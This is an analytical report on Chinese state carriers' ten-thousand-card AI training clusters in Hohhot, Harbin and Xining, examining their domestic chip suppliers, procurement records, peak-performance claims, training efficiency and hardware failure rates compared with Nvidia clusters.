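# Ten-thousand-card AI clusters on domestic chips at China Mobile and China Unicom

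## What a ten-thousand-card cluster is and why state carriers build them

A ten-thousand-card cluster (万卡集群) is a computing site where a fast network joins ten thousand or more AI accelerator cards so they can work on a single job. An accelerator card, or card, is a processor board built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example, and Huawei's Ascend 910B is a Chinese counterpart. In 2024 and 2025 China's state telecom operators, or carriers, opened several such clusters using mostly or only domestic chips, meaning accelerators designed by Chinese companies, wherever they are made. China Mobile's main sites are in Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, and Harbin, in the north-east. China Unicom's is in Xining, the capital of the western province of Qinghai. Most public figures about these sites come from the carriers themselves, often through state media.

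The term is used both for clusters whose cards all work together and for clusters that serve many users at once. Economic Information Daily's *一个万卡智算集群构建“超级大脑”* (2026), from a newspaper of the state news agency Xinhua, defines the cluster as more than ten thousand cards that work together as a whole. Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) gives the same card count but adds that such a cluster can serve hundreds or even thousands of companies at once. Serving that many companies means running many small jobs side by side, which puts far less demand on the network than one enormous job. Hohhot, with about 20,000 cards, seems to do a good deal of this. According to Economic Information Daily, its users have trained a model for oil and gas wells, a campus assistant and a model that grades forage grass, and it is hard to see why any of these would need ten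 thousand cards together. The number of cards installed at a site therefore doesn't show how many have ever trained one model.

### Why the cards have to work as one

Training a large AI model on one card would take too long, so the work is split across thousands. Consider a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and a training text of 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^24 in total. Suppose a card can do at most 0.4 PFLOPS, where one PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, and uses 30% of that capacity for useful work. One card would need almost 1,600 years. Ten thousand cards would need 58 days if they lost no efficiency by working together.

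Memory is a second constraint. For every parameter, the usual training method stores its value, the latest correction to it and some running averages, which together take about 16 bytes. That comes to 1.6 terabytes for this model, or 25 times the memory of a 64-gigabyte card.

Engineers therefore split the work in several ways at once. Under data parallelism, separate groups of cards each hold a full copy of the model and process different text. Within a group, tensor parallelism divides the large matrix multiplications inside a layer among a few cards, usually in the same server, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different servers, which pass intermediate results from one to the next. In each step, every group computes a gradient, a set of corrections to the model based on the text it processed. The cards average these gradients over the network and all apply the same correction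 before starting the next step. A step takes seconds, and a long run has hundreds of thousands of them.

Because of that averaging, each step takes as long as the slowest card needs. If 9,999 cards finish a step in five seconds and one overheated card takes six, the step takes six, and the cluster loses a sixth of its capacity. A dead card is worse because the job stops until operators replace it and reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. The checkpoint limits the loss to the work done since the last save, so Economic Information Daily overstates the risk when it writes that any failed card or delayed transfer could ruin an entire run. Failures are still frequent at this size. Global Times, relaying a local newspaper, presents a daily equipment failure rate of 0.3 per 1,000 in the first phase of a Shenzhen cluster as an achievement. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000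 devices would lose three a day.

### Peak rate, utilisation and speed-up

Most announcements give a cluster's theoretical peak, which is the number of cards times the peak of one card and can be calculated before any card has run. Ten thousand of the cards in the example above have a combined peak of 4,000 PFLOPS, or 4 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second). The peak depends on numerical precision. Training mostly uses 16 bits per number, and FP16 is the common 16-bit format. Many chips do twice as many operations per second at 8 bits, so a peak quoted without its precision can mislead by a factor of two. Peaks below are for FP16 unless otherwise noted.

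To compare sites with different chips, analysts divide a cluster's peak computing speed by that of one Nvidia H100, about 0.99 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, and call the result H100-equivalents. MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025) cites China Mobile's annual results, which put the AI capacity the company itself had built by the end of 2024 at 29.2 EFLOPS, or roughly 29,500 H100-equivalents across all its sites. The conversion leaves out memory, the network between the cards and software quality, all of which affect how much of the peak a training job can use.

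Model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, measures that share:

MFU ≈ (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of cards × peak per card)

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and computing the corrections afterwards takes about four more operations. The formula counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any one token. If the 10,000 cards in the example process 2 million tokens per second, the numerator is 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second, the denominator is 4 × 10^18, and MFU is 30%.

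The formula is approximate because it leaves out some of the arithmetic that grows with the length of the text, but an outsider who knows the model, the token rate, the card count and the card's peak speed can use it to check a claim. Two practices can still inflate the result. Engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. MFU excludes this repeated work, so a team that counts it will report a higher number. Teams may also measure MFU over a smooth stretch of training, which leaves out the hours lost to failures.

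Carriers more often quote the linear speed-up ratio, which is how much faster a job runs on more cards, divided by how much faster it would run if speed rose in proportion to the number of cards. Tang Xuwen, who heads computing operations at China Mobile's Inner Mongolia branch, told Economic Information Daily that Hohhot's ratio is above 90%. If the comparison was between 1,000 cards and 10,000, the job ran more than nine times as fast on the larger number. Tang didn't give the starting number, though, and a high ratio at 10,000 cards is much easier to reach when starting from 5,000 cards than from eight.

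A more basic limit is that the ratio compares a cluster only with a smaller version of itself. For example, a cluster that reaches 20% MFU on 1,000 cards and keeps 92% of that at 10,000 would end up at 18.4%, while one that starts at 40% and keeps only 85% would end up at 34%. The first cluster has the better speed-up ratio but gets little more than half as much training out of each unit of peak compute. A high ratio is decent evidence that the network and scheduling work, but no evidence of how the cards compare with Nvidia's.

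### The carriers

China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom are the country's three large telephone and broadband operators, all under state control. Each also has a cloud business that rents out computing, so they can sell a cluster's capacity as well as use it for their own models. MLex reports that China Mobile planned to invest 37.3 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in computing power in 2025.

The carriers also already have much of what a cluster needs. China Mobile's Hohhot campus covers 1,402 mu (about 93 hectares) in a windy, sunny region, and gets some of its electricity directly from renewable plants. Li Chenggui, a deputy manager of the company's data centre there, told Economic Information Daily about an exploratory scheme to match computing work to the power supply. Operators would add training and real-time processing when solar output is high, move storage and offline use of trained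 models to windy nights, and use batteries and the grid when both solar and wind run short. With liquid cooling, the site's power usage effectiveness (total electricity divided by what the computing equipment uses) gets as low as 1.15, meaning that cooling and everything else add 15% to the electricity used for computing.

China Mobile's fibre backbone also matters, both for bringing in customers' data and for answering users in Beijing from a finished model that runs in Inner Mongolia, where land and power are easier to find. Economic Information Daily puts the one-way delay between Hohhot and Beijing at as little as 3.5 milliseconds and says the network meets the needs of model training. That is only partly right, because the constant exchange between cards during training stays inside the site, where delays have to be far shorter than a millisecond.

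State ownership affects which chips the carriers buy. A private cloud company that filled its data centers with less familiar chips would risk losing customers to a rival with Nvidia cards. A carrier faces the same risk, but its owner wants domestic chips to succeed, and a large order gives a young chip maker revenue and a chance to find faults in its chips. According to MLex, China Mobile has said that the national AI computing network it plans to build by 2028 will run entirely on domestic chips.

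### The chip makers

Eight Chinese designers come up repeatedly in connection with these clusters:

- Huawei, the telecom equipment maker, designs the Ascend 910B and the later 910C, which puts two processor dies in one package. Programs run on them through CANN, Huawei's own software layer.
- T-Head is the chip unit of the internet company Alibaba. MLex names it as the main supplier at Xining, though it gives the operator there as China Telecom, where it should be China Unicom.
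- Biren, in Shanghai, makes general-purpose graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells. China Mobile uses them in Hohhot.
- MetaX, also in Shanghai, makes GPUs too, and is among the suppliers at Xining.
- Cambricon, a Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, took part in building the Harbin cluster.
- Kunlun chips come from Kunlunxin, the chip business of the search company Baidu. Henan Kunlun Technology, a winner in a China Mobile tender, is a different firm that sells servers with Huawei's chips.
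- Iluvatar CoreX, known in Chinese as Tianshu Zhixin, is another Shanghai GPU maker.
- Zhonghao Xinying, in Hangzhou, builds processors along the lines of Google's TPU, a chip specialised for matrix arithmetic.

This variety makes it hard to use ten thousand cards as a single cluster. Each maker tends to have its own drivers and programming tools, and according to Economic Information Daily, the lack of a common standard reduces utilisation. China Mobile manages the different brands in Hohhot through a single platform, Jiutian. Spreading one training job over several brands is much harder than sending each job to a suitable brand, because the slower cards hold back the faster ones at every step unless engineers give the slower cards less work. A site with 20,000 cards from different makers may therefore function as several smaller clusters for training.

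### US export controls

The US government has required export licences for Nvidia's most powerful chips bound for China since August 2022, starting with the A100 and H100. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, introduced general controls on advanced computing chips from any company in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions with slower links between chips, until the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), of 17 October 2023, dropped link speed as a criterion, added a limit on performance density and extended the controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia (2025) that even the H20, a weaker chip made to fit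 the 2023 limits, needed a licence, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. The bureau loosened its policy on 15 January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on condition that shipments of a product to China and Macau stay within half of its US volume. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached China only in August, under Beijing's own import licences. On 17 November Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Two days later the bureau's *Addressing Remote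 Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect, requiring a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

The carriers probably bought Chinese chips only partly because they could not buy American ones. MLex writes that they had bought foreign chips only occasionally, and that demand for the H20 came more from private companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. AsiaOne names the same three among the ten H200 buyers with US approval. Beijing has also held back chips that Washington would allow. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Chinese approval.

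Still, the US export controls gave a carrier planning a site in 2023 or 2024 a good reason to look for alternatives to Nvidia. A training cluster works best with thousands of matching cards and needs a supply of spares for years, and no one could guarantee that for Nvidia's products. Domestic chips also carried a supply risk. The 2022 rules restricted chip-making equipment as well, and in 2023 the US added two Chinese chip developers, Biren and Moore Threads, to its Entity List, after which foundries needed a US licence to supply them with chips.

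## What announcements and purchase records show about size and chips

When China's carriers open a cluster, they announce its card count and theoretical peak performance, but usually don't name the chip makers. Their server purchase records give the quantity, price and winning bidders, usually without the site. Working out whose chips a site uses therefore mostly means matching announcements with purchase records.

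### The three openings

China Mobile said on 28 April 2024 that its Hohhot centre was in operation, with about 20,000 cards and a peak of 6.7 EFLOPS, according to Yicai, a Shanghai business news service. Science and Technology Daily (2024), whose reporter toured the centre that August, writes that "all the clusters" went online only on 28 June. It puts the count at 19,000 cards in one passage and about 20,000 in another. The plural "clusters" suggests that Hohhot has several clusters rather than one network of 20,000 cards.

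The reports also differ on what "85% domestic" means. Yicai applies the figure to the number of chips, Science and Technology Daily to computing power. These measures would give different shares if the foreign chips are faster than the Chinese ones, because a smaller number of them could then supply 15% of the computing power. If the figure refers to the number of chips, up to 3,000 would be foreign. Neither report names their maker. Most of the site is cooled with cold plates, which are metal plates on the chips with liquid running through them.

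China Mobile's Harbin center opened on 30 August 2024 with 18,000 cards in a single cluster and 6.9 EFLOPS at FP16, Science and Technology Daily reported at the time. Nine days earlier, China Daily's *China's largest AI computing center to be launched in Harbin* (2024) had given 6.6 EFLOPS for the same number of cards, and nobody seems to have explained the difference. China Mobile used Chinese-made, air-cooled network equipment in two tiers. In the usual two-tier layout, servers plug into a lower tier of switches and an upper tier connects those switches, so data passes through at most three switches between any two servers. Connecting 18,000 cards with only two tiers requires switches with many ports, and China Mobile presented the site as a test of the limits of domestic equipment.

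The state broadcaster CCTV showed China Unicom's Xining site on its evening news in September 2025. Reuters reported from the footage that the site had 3,579 PFLOPS of computing power from nearly 23,000 domestic chips. Alibaba's T-Head had supplied about 72% of them, or some 16,500, and the other suppliers included MetaX, Biren and Zhonghao Xinying. The provincial government's website gives 20,000 PFLOPS as the capacity of the finished centre, and some headlines and summaries confuse the two figures. At the present average per card, 20,000 PFLOPS would take about 128,000 cards.

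The cluster appears to belong to China Unicom's Sanjiangyuan data centre, south of the city. The average temperature there is 3.9°C, which Huanqiu, a state-run news site, says cuts the energy needed for cooling by 40%. Huanqiu also describes a solar and battery microgrid that supplies the data centre with about 10 million kilowatt-hours a year. That averages 1.1 megawatts, or 50 watts for each of 23,000 cards. A card of this kind draws several hundred watts, so most of the electricity must come from elsewhere.

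### Equal card counts, unequal clusters

Dividing each peak by the card count gives the average rate per card, shown here in TFLOPS (thousandths of a PFLOPS). Dividing each peak by 989 TFLOPS, Nvidia's published FP16 peak for dense arithmetic on the H100, gives the number of H100-equivalents. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for sparse arithmetic, which skips some of the zeros and which ordinary training can't use.

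| Site | Cards | Peak, PFLOPS | TFLOPS per card | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hohhot | about 20,000 | 6,700 | 335 | 6,800 |
| Harbin | 18,000 | 6,900 | 383 | 7,000 |
| Xining | nearly 23,000 | 3,579 | 156 | 3,600 |

Of the three "ten-thousand-card clusters", Xining has the most cards but the lowest peak performance. The average card in Harbin is rated at about two and a half times the performance of the average card in Xining, so China Unicom would need about 44,000 cards in its present Xining mix to match Harbin. The three clusters have 61,000 cards in total, with a combined peak performance equal to that of about 17,400 H100s.

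Rounding doesn't explain the gap. If Hohhot has 19,000 cards instead of 20,000, its average rises to 353 TFLOPS, further from Xining's. Numerical precision could matter more, since Reuters doesn't give it for Xining. If China Unicom quoted an 8-bit peak, Xining's FP16 figure would be even lower.

The Xining cards could still be a good purchase despite their low peak arithmetic rate. T-Head's PPU, which CCTV's report compared with Nvidia's H20, has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, and memory size and speed often limit a finished model's performance more than arithmetic does. Training a large model from scratch, though, depends heavily on the arithmetic rate.

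### What the carriers bought

China Mobile bought 1,204 AI servers in September 2023, 1,250 in January 2024 and 7,994 in one tender that spring, according to Yang (2024), in *运营商启动新一轮集采 AI服务器需求旺盛*. Chen and Liu (2024), in *中移动公布191亿AI服务器大单，高度重视AI算力投资机会*, a note for the broker Kaiyuan Securities, put the spring order at 19.1 billion yuan before tax. Training servers of this kind usually hold eight cards, so the order would be about 64,000 cards at roughly 299,000 yuan each, including the rest of the server and its accessories.

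The tender notice called the machines "AI training servers for specific scenarios" and left Huawei out, but the winners give it away. Chen and Liu list seven of them:

- Kunlun Technology, 21.05%
- Huakun Zhenyu, 17.54%
- Powerleader, 15.79%
- Baixin, 14.04%
- Changjiang Computing, 12.28%
- Shenzhou Kuntai, 10.53%
- Xiangjiang Kunpeng, 8.77%

The order was very probably all or nearly all for Ascend cards. MLex identifies Kunlun, Huakun Zhenyu and Changjiang (which it calls Wuhan Yangtze Computing) as Huawei partners that sell servers with Ascend processors. Powerleader later won part of an Ascend-only order. Shenzhou Kuntai says on its website that it supplied China Mobile with more than 400 servers based on Huawei's Kunpeng and Ascend processors. These five companies took 77% of the contract. Xiangjiang Kunpeng's name includes the name of Huawei's server processor.

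China Mobile was more open about the chips it was buying in its 2025–26 tender, where one package was named after Huawei's CANN software. MLex, citing the national procurement portal, lists the winners as Kunlun, Huakun Zhenyu and Changjiang again. The package's name suggests that other packages were for other chips. Wallstreetcn's *The three major telecom operators have launched a battle for computing power* (2025) reports a China Mobile server purchase of more than 5 billion yuan that went mainly to ZTE and H3C, neither of which is a usual Ascend seller.

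China Unicom also bought from that group. Its April 2024 tender was for 2,503 AI servers, and Chen and Liu list the winners as Kunlun, Powerleader, Changjiang and a fourth company, Hongxin Software. At eight cards each, the servers would hold about 20,000 cards, nearly as many as Xining has. Most of the cards are probably Ascend. The award doesn't list the servers' destination, so China Unicom may well have a second site, or several smaller ones, with about as much hardware in total as Xining.

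In its October 2023 purchase, China Telecom planned to buy 4,175 servers, of which only 1,977, or 47%, were domestic models. MLex's remark that the carriers used to buy foreign chips "occasionally" therefore looks like an understatement, at least for China Telecom.

The $390 million that Reuters reports for China Unicom's Xining site appears to cover only the computing capacity already installed. Spread over the installed 3,579 PFLOPS, it comes to about $109,000 per PFLOPS. At tender prices, China Mobile's order of 7,994 servers works out to nearly the same amount per PFLOPS, if their cards match those in Harbin. At that rate, Xining's full 20,000 PFLOPS would cost about $2.2 billion.

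### How far "largely Huawei Ascend" holds

The Harbin cluster probably uses mostly Huawei Ascend chips. The Xining cluster does not, and it is uncertain whether the Hohhot cluster did when it opened. The common description of the carriers' clusters as largely Ascend is therefore not accurate for all of them.

Reports of the Harbin cluster's opening don't name the chip maker. *Cloud-based intelligent computing center ten-thousand card cluster innovation and practice* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper by China Mobile engineers, describes a cluster of 18,432 domestic NPUs. NPU (neural processing unit) is Huawei's usual term for an Ascend chip, though other makers also use it. The abstract gives no location, but of the clusters China Mobile had opened by then, only Harbin fits the count. Dividing Harbin's 6.9 EFLOPS by 18,432 gives 374 TFLOPS per card.

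That rate fits the Ascend 910B. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025), a set of slides by the director of a Huawei software laboratory, lists the company's CloudMatrix system at 300 PFLOPS for 384 Ascend 910C processors, or 781 TFLOPS each. Each 910C has two dies, so the figure per die is about 390 TFLOPS, and a 910B has roughly one such die.

Cambricon's reported part in building Harbin could mean anything from thousands of cards to a small trial. *Practice of large language model training optimization based on large-scale AI cluster* (Lou, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the 2024 paper, reports a training job on 16,384 domestic NPUs. A job of that size would normally use one type of card throughout. If this one did, and it ran in Harbin, at most 2,048 of the 18,432 cards there could be of another make. Cambricon could in principle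 have supplied the 16,384, but this is unlikely because the purchase records point so strongly to Huawei's partners.

Hohhot has a wider mix of chips. China Daily's *Hohhot's three intelligent computing centers deploy DeepSeek* lists Ascend, Biren, Tianshu (Iluvatar CoreX) and Kunlun chips there but doesn't give their shares. China Mobile bought 1,250 servers in early 2024, and the main winning bidders were Kunlun and Huakun Zhenyu. Of those servers, 1,144 were liquid-cooled, like most of Hohhot's. If all 1,144 went to Hohhot with eight Ascend cards each, they would account for about 9,200 cards, a little under half the site, which is a rough upper limit for that batch. The 1,204 servers from September 2023 may have added more. Ascend was probably the largest single make in Hohhot in 2024, but it is unclear whether it was the majority.

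Huawei is not among the suppliers Reuters lists for Xining, nor among the companies whose chips China Unicom planned to buy next (Tecorigin, Moore Threads and Enflame). The "domestic" chips there may also have been made outside China. *Alibaba secures China Unicom as AI chip client* (Tomás, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured an earlier generation of Alibaba's AI chips, and that Alibaba had only recently moved a new one to a factory in China. Neither report establishes which factory made the cards in Xining.

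### Hohhot's 2026 expansion

China Mobile has since made Hohhot much more reliant on Huawei's Ascend chips. *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site Kuai Keji, reports two orders for Ascend "supernodes", systems in which very fast links join many servers so that their cards behave more like one computer. China Mobile ordered 6,208 cards in April for 2.06 billion yuan, and in August it named the proposed winners for another 3,840, in 480 servers, at about 1.29 billion yuan. The two orders total 10,048 cards for 3.35 billion yuan, or about 333,000 yuan per card.

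| Proposed winner, August 2026 | Package | Cards | Million yuan before tax | Yuan per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changjiang Computing | 1 | 1,920 | 621 | 323,000 |
| Powerleader | 1 | 768 | 248 | 323,000 |
| Henan Kunlun | 2 | 768 | 283 | 368,000 |
| Huakun Zhenyu | 2 | 384 | 142 | 370,000 |

The headline of Securities Times' *超7亿元！长江计算中标中国移动人工智能超节点设备采购项目* puts Changjiang's share at more than 700 million yuan. This is probably the 621 million yuan sum plus China's 13% value-added tax, which brings it to 702 million.

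Some of the 3,840 cards could go to sites other than Hohhot, although Kuai Keji writes that all of them are for Hohhot. Jiujiu (2026), in *中国移动人工智能超节点设备集采，规模为3840卡*, reported for the telecom news site C114 that the tender notice combined equipment for Hohhot's expansion with a supplementary purchase under China Mobile's central supernode programme. The 14% difference in price between the packages would fit two different configurations, but it doesn't show which package is for which purpose.

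The new cards were probably not running by autumn. On 30 October, Economic Information Daily still put Hohhot's total at about 20,000 cards, and builders had only just finished the expansion's two buildings. Yicai's *全球运营商最大单体智算中心扩容项目竣工* (2026), citing Inner Mongolia Daily, reports a 2.7 billion yuan construction contract, 120 megawatts of power for computing equipment, and 16,700 PFLOPS of AI computing once the project is in service.

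If that last figure covers the whole site, the expansion adds 10,000 PFLOPS to the original 6,700. That is 995 TFLOPS for each of the 10,048 new cards, which is too high for a 910C at FP16 but very close to the 8-bit rate of Huawei's newer Ascend 950. Yang (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, reports 1 EFLOPS at FP8 for a supernode of 1,024 Ascend 950 cards, or 977 TFLOPS each. So the new total may well add an 8-bit peak to a 16-bit one. If the Ascend 950 runs half as fast at FP16, as many chips do, the expanded site would have about 11,700 PFLOPS at that precision, or 11,800 H100-equivalents instead of 16,900.

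This inference rests on a close match between numbers. The sentence in Yicai could also mean that the new buildings alone will hold 16,700 PFLOPS, which would take about 7,000 more cards than China Mobile has ordered, even at the 8-bit rate. The power supply would be large enough for that, since 120 megawatts is nearly 12 kilowatts for each of the 10,048 cards, several times what each one needs.

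### The third cluster

When China Mobile opened the Hohhot cluster, Gao Tongqing, a deputy general manager, said the company would bring three clusters with nearly 60,000 domestic chips in total into commercial use in 2024 (Ma and Yang, 2024, *AI data training supported by domestic chips, supercomputers*). Yicai names the other two sites as Harbin and Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province in the south-west. Hohhot and Harbin together have about 38,000 cards, of which perhaps 35,000 are domestic, so Guiyang would have needed at least 22,000 to reach that total.

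China Mobile doesn't seem to have announced an opening in Guiyang like those in Hohhot and Harbin. However, Huanqiu's *大模型算力爬坡,中国移动打造新型智算能力体系* (2024) lists Guizhou, Guiyang's province, among the places where the company already had AI computing centres in service that June, without giving sizes.

China Mobile's capacity figures suggest that a full-sized Guiyang cluster didn't exist by the end of 2024. Yang's 2024 article puts the company's AI computing capacity at 10.1 EFLOPS at the end of 2023, and the company reported 29.2 a year later, a rise of 19.1. Hohhot and Harbin account for 13.6 of that, which leaves 5.5 EFLOPS for all its other sites. A cluster of 22,000 cards like Harbin's would need 8.4. This calculation assumes China Mobile counted the same way both years, but the later figure excludes leased capacity and the earlier one may not. Still, the company more likely than not missed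 its promise for 2024, either by building less in Guiyang or by building it later.

### Rival titles and reporting errors

Hohhot and Harbin hold records for different measures of size. China Mobile said in April 2024 that Hohhot was the largest "single-site" centre of any telecom operator in the world, and a Yicai headline repeated the claim in October 2026. Harbin is the largest "single cluster" of any Chinese operator, meaning it has the most cards on one network. When Harbin opened, its peak rate of 6.9 EFLOPS exceeded Hohhot's 6.7, but China Daily later still called Hohhot the world's largest carrier-run centre.

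China Telecom opened a cluster at Lingang in Shanghai on 22 March 2024, five weeks before Hohhot. Its cloud unit's announcement (2024) describes the cluster as the first domestic liquid-cooled one in China with ten thousand cards in a single pool, and the 15,000-card centre around it as the country's largest of carrier grade. Hohhot, with 20,000 cards, then became the largest.

Most of these size records hold only among telecom operators. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) reports that a public computing platform in the capital had more than 10,000 PFLOPS by March 2025, well above either China Mobile site, though it doesn't specify the precision. In July 2026 the computer maker Sugon completed a 100,000-card cluster in Zhengzhou, which China Securities Journal (2026) reported as China's first at that scale with only domestic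 technology. Huawei also has a separate, larger data centre in the same Horinger area as China Mobile's Hohhot site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an estimate based partly on satellite images, puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about twelve times China Mobile's original centre.

Some published figures are wrong. Yicai explains Hohhot's 6.7 EFLOPS as 6.7 billion operations per second, which is too low by a factor of a billion. TechNode reports that a 155-million-yuan ($22 million) project at China Mobile's Guangdong branch, using Ascend 910C cards, delivers 160 EFLOPS at FP16. This figure is too high. It is more than five times all the AI capacity China Mobile had built by the end of 2024. At the performance per processor given in Tan's slides, it would require about 205,000 processors, at about 760 yuan each. The intended figure must be 160 PFLOPS, which about 205 processors could supply.

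MLex misnames the operator of the Xining site. It also lists Moore Threads and Enflame among the site's suppliers, but CCTV had shown them only as companies China Unicom planned to buy from.

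## What training reports show about performance against Nvidia clusters

Training reports are better evidence than purchase records of how much work the cards do once a site is running, but China Mobile has released very few. For Hohhot, the published linear speed-up ratio is above 90%, with no starting size given. Economic Information Daily reports that the longest uninterrupted training run there lasted 22 days. At Harbin, a model of the 100-billion-parameter class from China Mobile's Jiutian family had already trained stably over a long period when the site opened in August 2024, according to Science and Technology Daily. Neither article says how many cards those jobs used. No MFU figure for a China Mobile or China Unicom cluster turns up in research preprints, where China Telecom and Huawei publish theirs.

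### China Telecom's TeleChat2

The fullest public record from a state carrier is therefore China Telecom's. Its TeleChat2 model has 115 billion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses all of them for every token. The company trained it on 10 trillion tokens at a Shanghai centre with about 8,000 Ascend cards, having used 640 Nvidia A100s for the previous version. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, give the MFU for four set-ups:

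| Cards | Tokens per sequence | Tokens per step | Layer blocks per card | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8,000 | 1 million | 1 | 36.3% |
| 4,096 | 8,000 | 4 million | 2 | 33.8% |
| 6,144 | 8,000 | 6 million | 3 | 34.1% |
| 4,096 | 128,000 | 4 million | 2 | 34.5% |

The job used 36.3% of peak performance on 512 cards and 34.1% on 6,144, so it retained 94% of its per-card efficiency. China Telecom could advertise that as a 94% speed-up ratio, which would sound at least as good as Hohhot's, even though about two-thirds of the peak went unused at both sizes.

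Even the 94% depends on how well the engineers tuned the smaller job. In pipeline parallelism, data pass from the first layers to the last, and the corrections then come back in the opposite direction. The cards with the last layers therefore stand idle at the start of each step and again at the end, while those with the first layers wait in between for the corrections to reach them. The idle share of the time is

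(p − 1) ÷ (v × n + p − 1)

where p is the number of pipeline stages, n the number of small batches that pass through each pipeline per step, and v the number of separate blocks of layers on each card. More blocks mean shorter waits but more communication.

If each small batch was a single sequence, the 512-card job had p = 8, n = 16 and v = 1, and its cards were idle 30% of the time. The 6,144-card job had only eight sequences per pipeline but three blocks per card, so its cards were idle 23% of the time. With three blocks per card, the smaller job would have been idle 13% of the time and might have reached an MFU of about 45%. The larger job's MFU would then be 75% of the smaller job's, instead of 94%. The 75% is a rough lower limit because it ignores the extra communication that three blocks would need, but it shows how an untuned baseline can raise a speed-up ratio.

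### Counting failures

Wang and colleagues list 184 hardware failures during TeleChat2's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Optical modules, which connect the servers to the fibre network, account for 36 of them and the cards' high-bandwidth memory for 33. They also report a mean time between failures of 4 days and a longest uninterrupted session of 288 hours, or 12 days.

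The first two figures can't be reconciled without a stated period or definition, since 184 failures at one every 4 days would take two years. The run was probably much shorter. It needed 6 × 115 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens, or 6.9 × 10^24 operations. The report doesn't give the cards' peak, but Harbin's average is 374 TFLOPS. *AsyncHZP* (2025), a paper on training methods, describes unnamed accelerators with 64 gigabytes of memory and "300+ TFLOPS", which would fit a slower version of the Ascend 910B. With a peak in that range, 6,144 cards at 34.1% MFU would have needed between 100 and 130 days, and a failure would have occurred every 13 to 17 hours on average.

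The two figures probably count different things. The 4-day mean refers to "core cluster hardware" and may cover only the later part of the run, after China Telecom had tightened its inspections. The list of 184 covers all of pretraining and includes parts such as hard drives, which can fail without stopping a job.

The choice matters a great deal in a comparison with Nvidia clusters. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe two jobs on 9,600 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, to which the H100 belongs. A dense model had 175 incidents in three months, and a mixture-of-experts model had 125 in one month. These totals include 20 and 31 restarts that engineers made on purpose. The paper also cites the standard reference point from 2024, Meta's training of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, with a hardware failure about every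 2.78 hours. Multiplying the time between events by the number of cards allows for the different cluster sizes:

| Run | Events counted | Hours between events | Card-hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | hardware failures | 2.78 | 46,000 |
| ByteDance mixture-of-experts, 9,600 GPUs | all but deliberate restarts | 7.7 | 74,000 |
| ByteDance dense, 9,600 GPUs | all but deliberate restarts | 13.9 | 134,000 |
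| TeleChat2, 6,144 Ascend cards, from the list | hardware failures | 13–17 (estimate) | 82,000–102,000 |
| TeleChat2, from the stated mean | core hardware failures | 96 | 590,000 |

China Telecom's cluster was about as reliable per card as the Nvidia clusters, judging by its list of failures, although ByteDance's counts include software faults and China Telecom's don't. The cluster's stated mean would make it 13 times as reliable as Meta's, which is much harder to believe.

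Judging by the failure rates in the table, Hohhot's 22-day record would be remarkable for a job on ten thousand cards but fairly ordinary for one on a few hundred. At Meta's rate, a job that averaged 22 days between failures would have only 86 cards. The longest of a hundred gaps is typically about five times the mean, so a job with a 22-day record could have about 450 cards, or between 800 and 1,000 at the rate from TeleChat2's list.

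Engineers sometimes interrupt training on purpose. One ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs was split into 28 runs over ten days, partly because engineers kept installing faster code. The share of elapsed time spent on productive training is therefore a more useful measure than the length of unbroken runs. Wan and colleagues put that share at up to 97% for the 9,600-GPU jobs. China Telecom's weekly uptime of more than 99% isn't directly comparable, because a cluster can be up while a job is reloading a checkpoint or repeating lost work.

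### Later runs on Ascend cards

China Telecom has since trained larger models, which use a mixture-of-experts design and have up to 1.1 trillion parameters. The largest was trained on 8,192 Ascend devices. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls their MFU high but gives no number. It is more specific about the faults that were fixed. To save power, the cards lowered their clock speed whenever operations were very short, as many are in a mixture-of-experts model. A firmware change raised throughput by 25–30% on 4,096 devices, so the cluster had been losing a fifth or more of its possible speed, even though its theoretical peak was unchanged.

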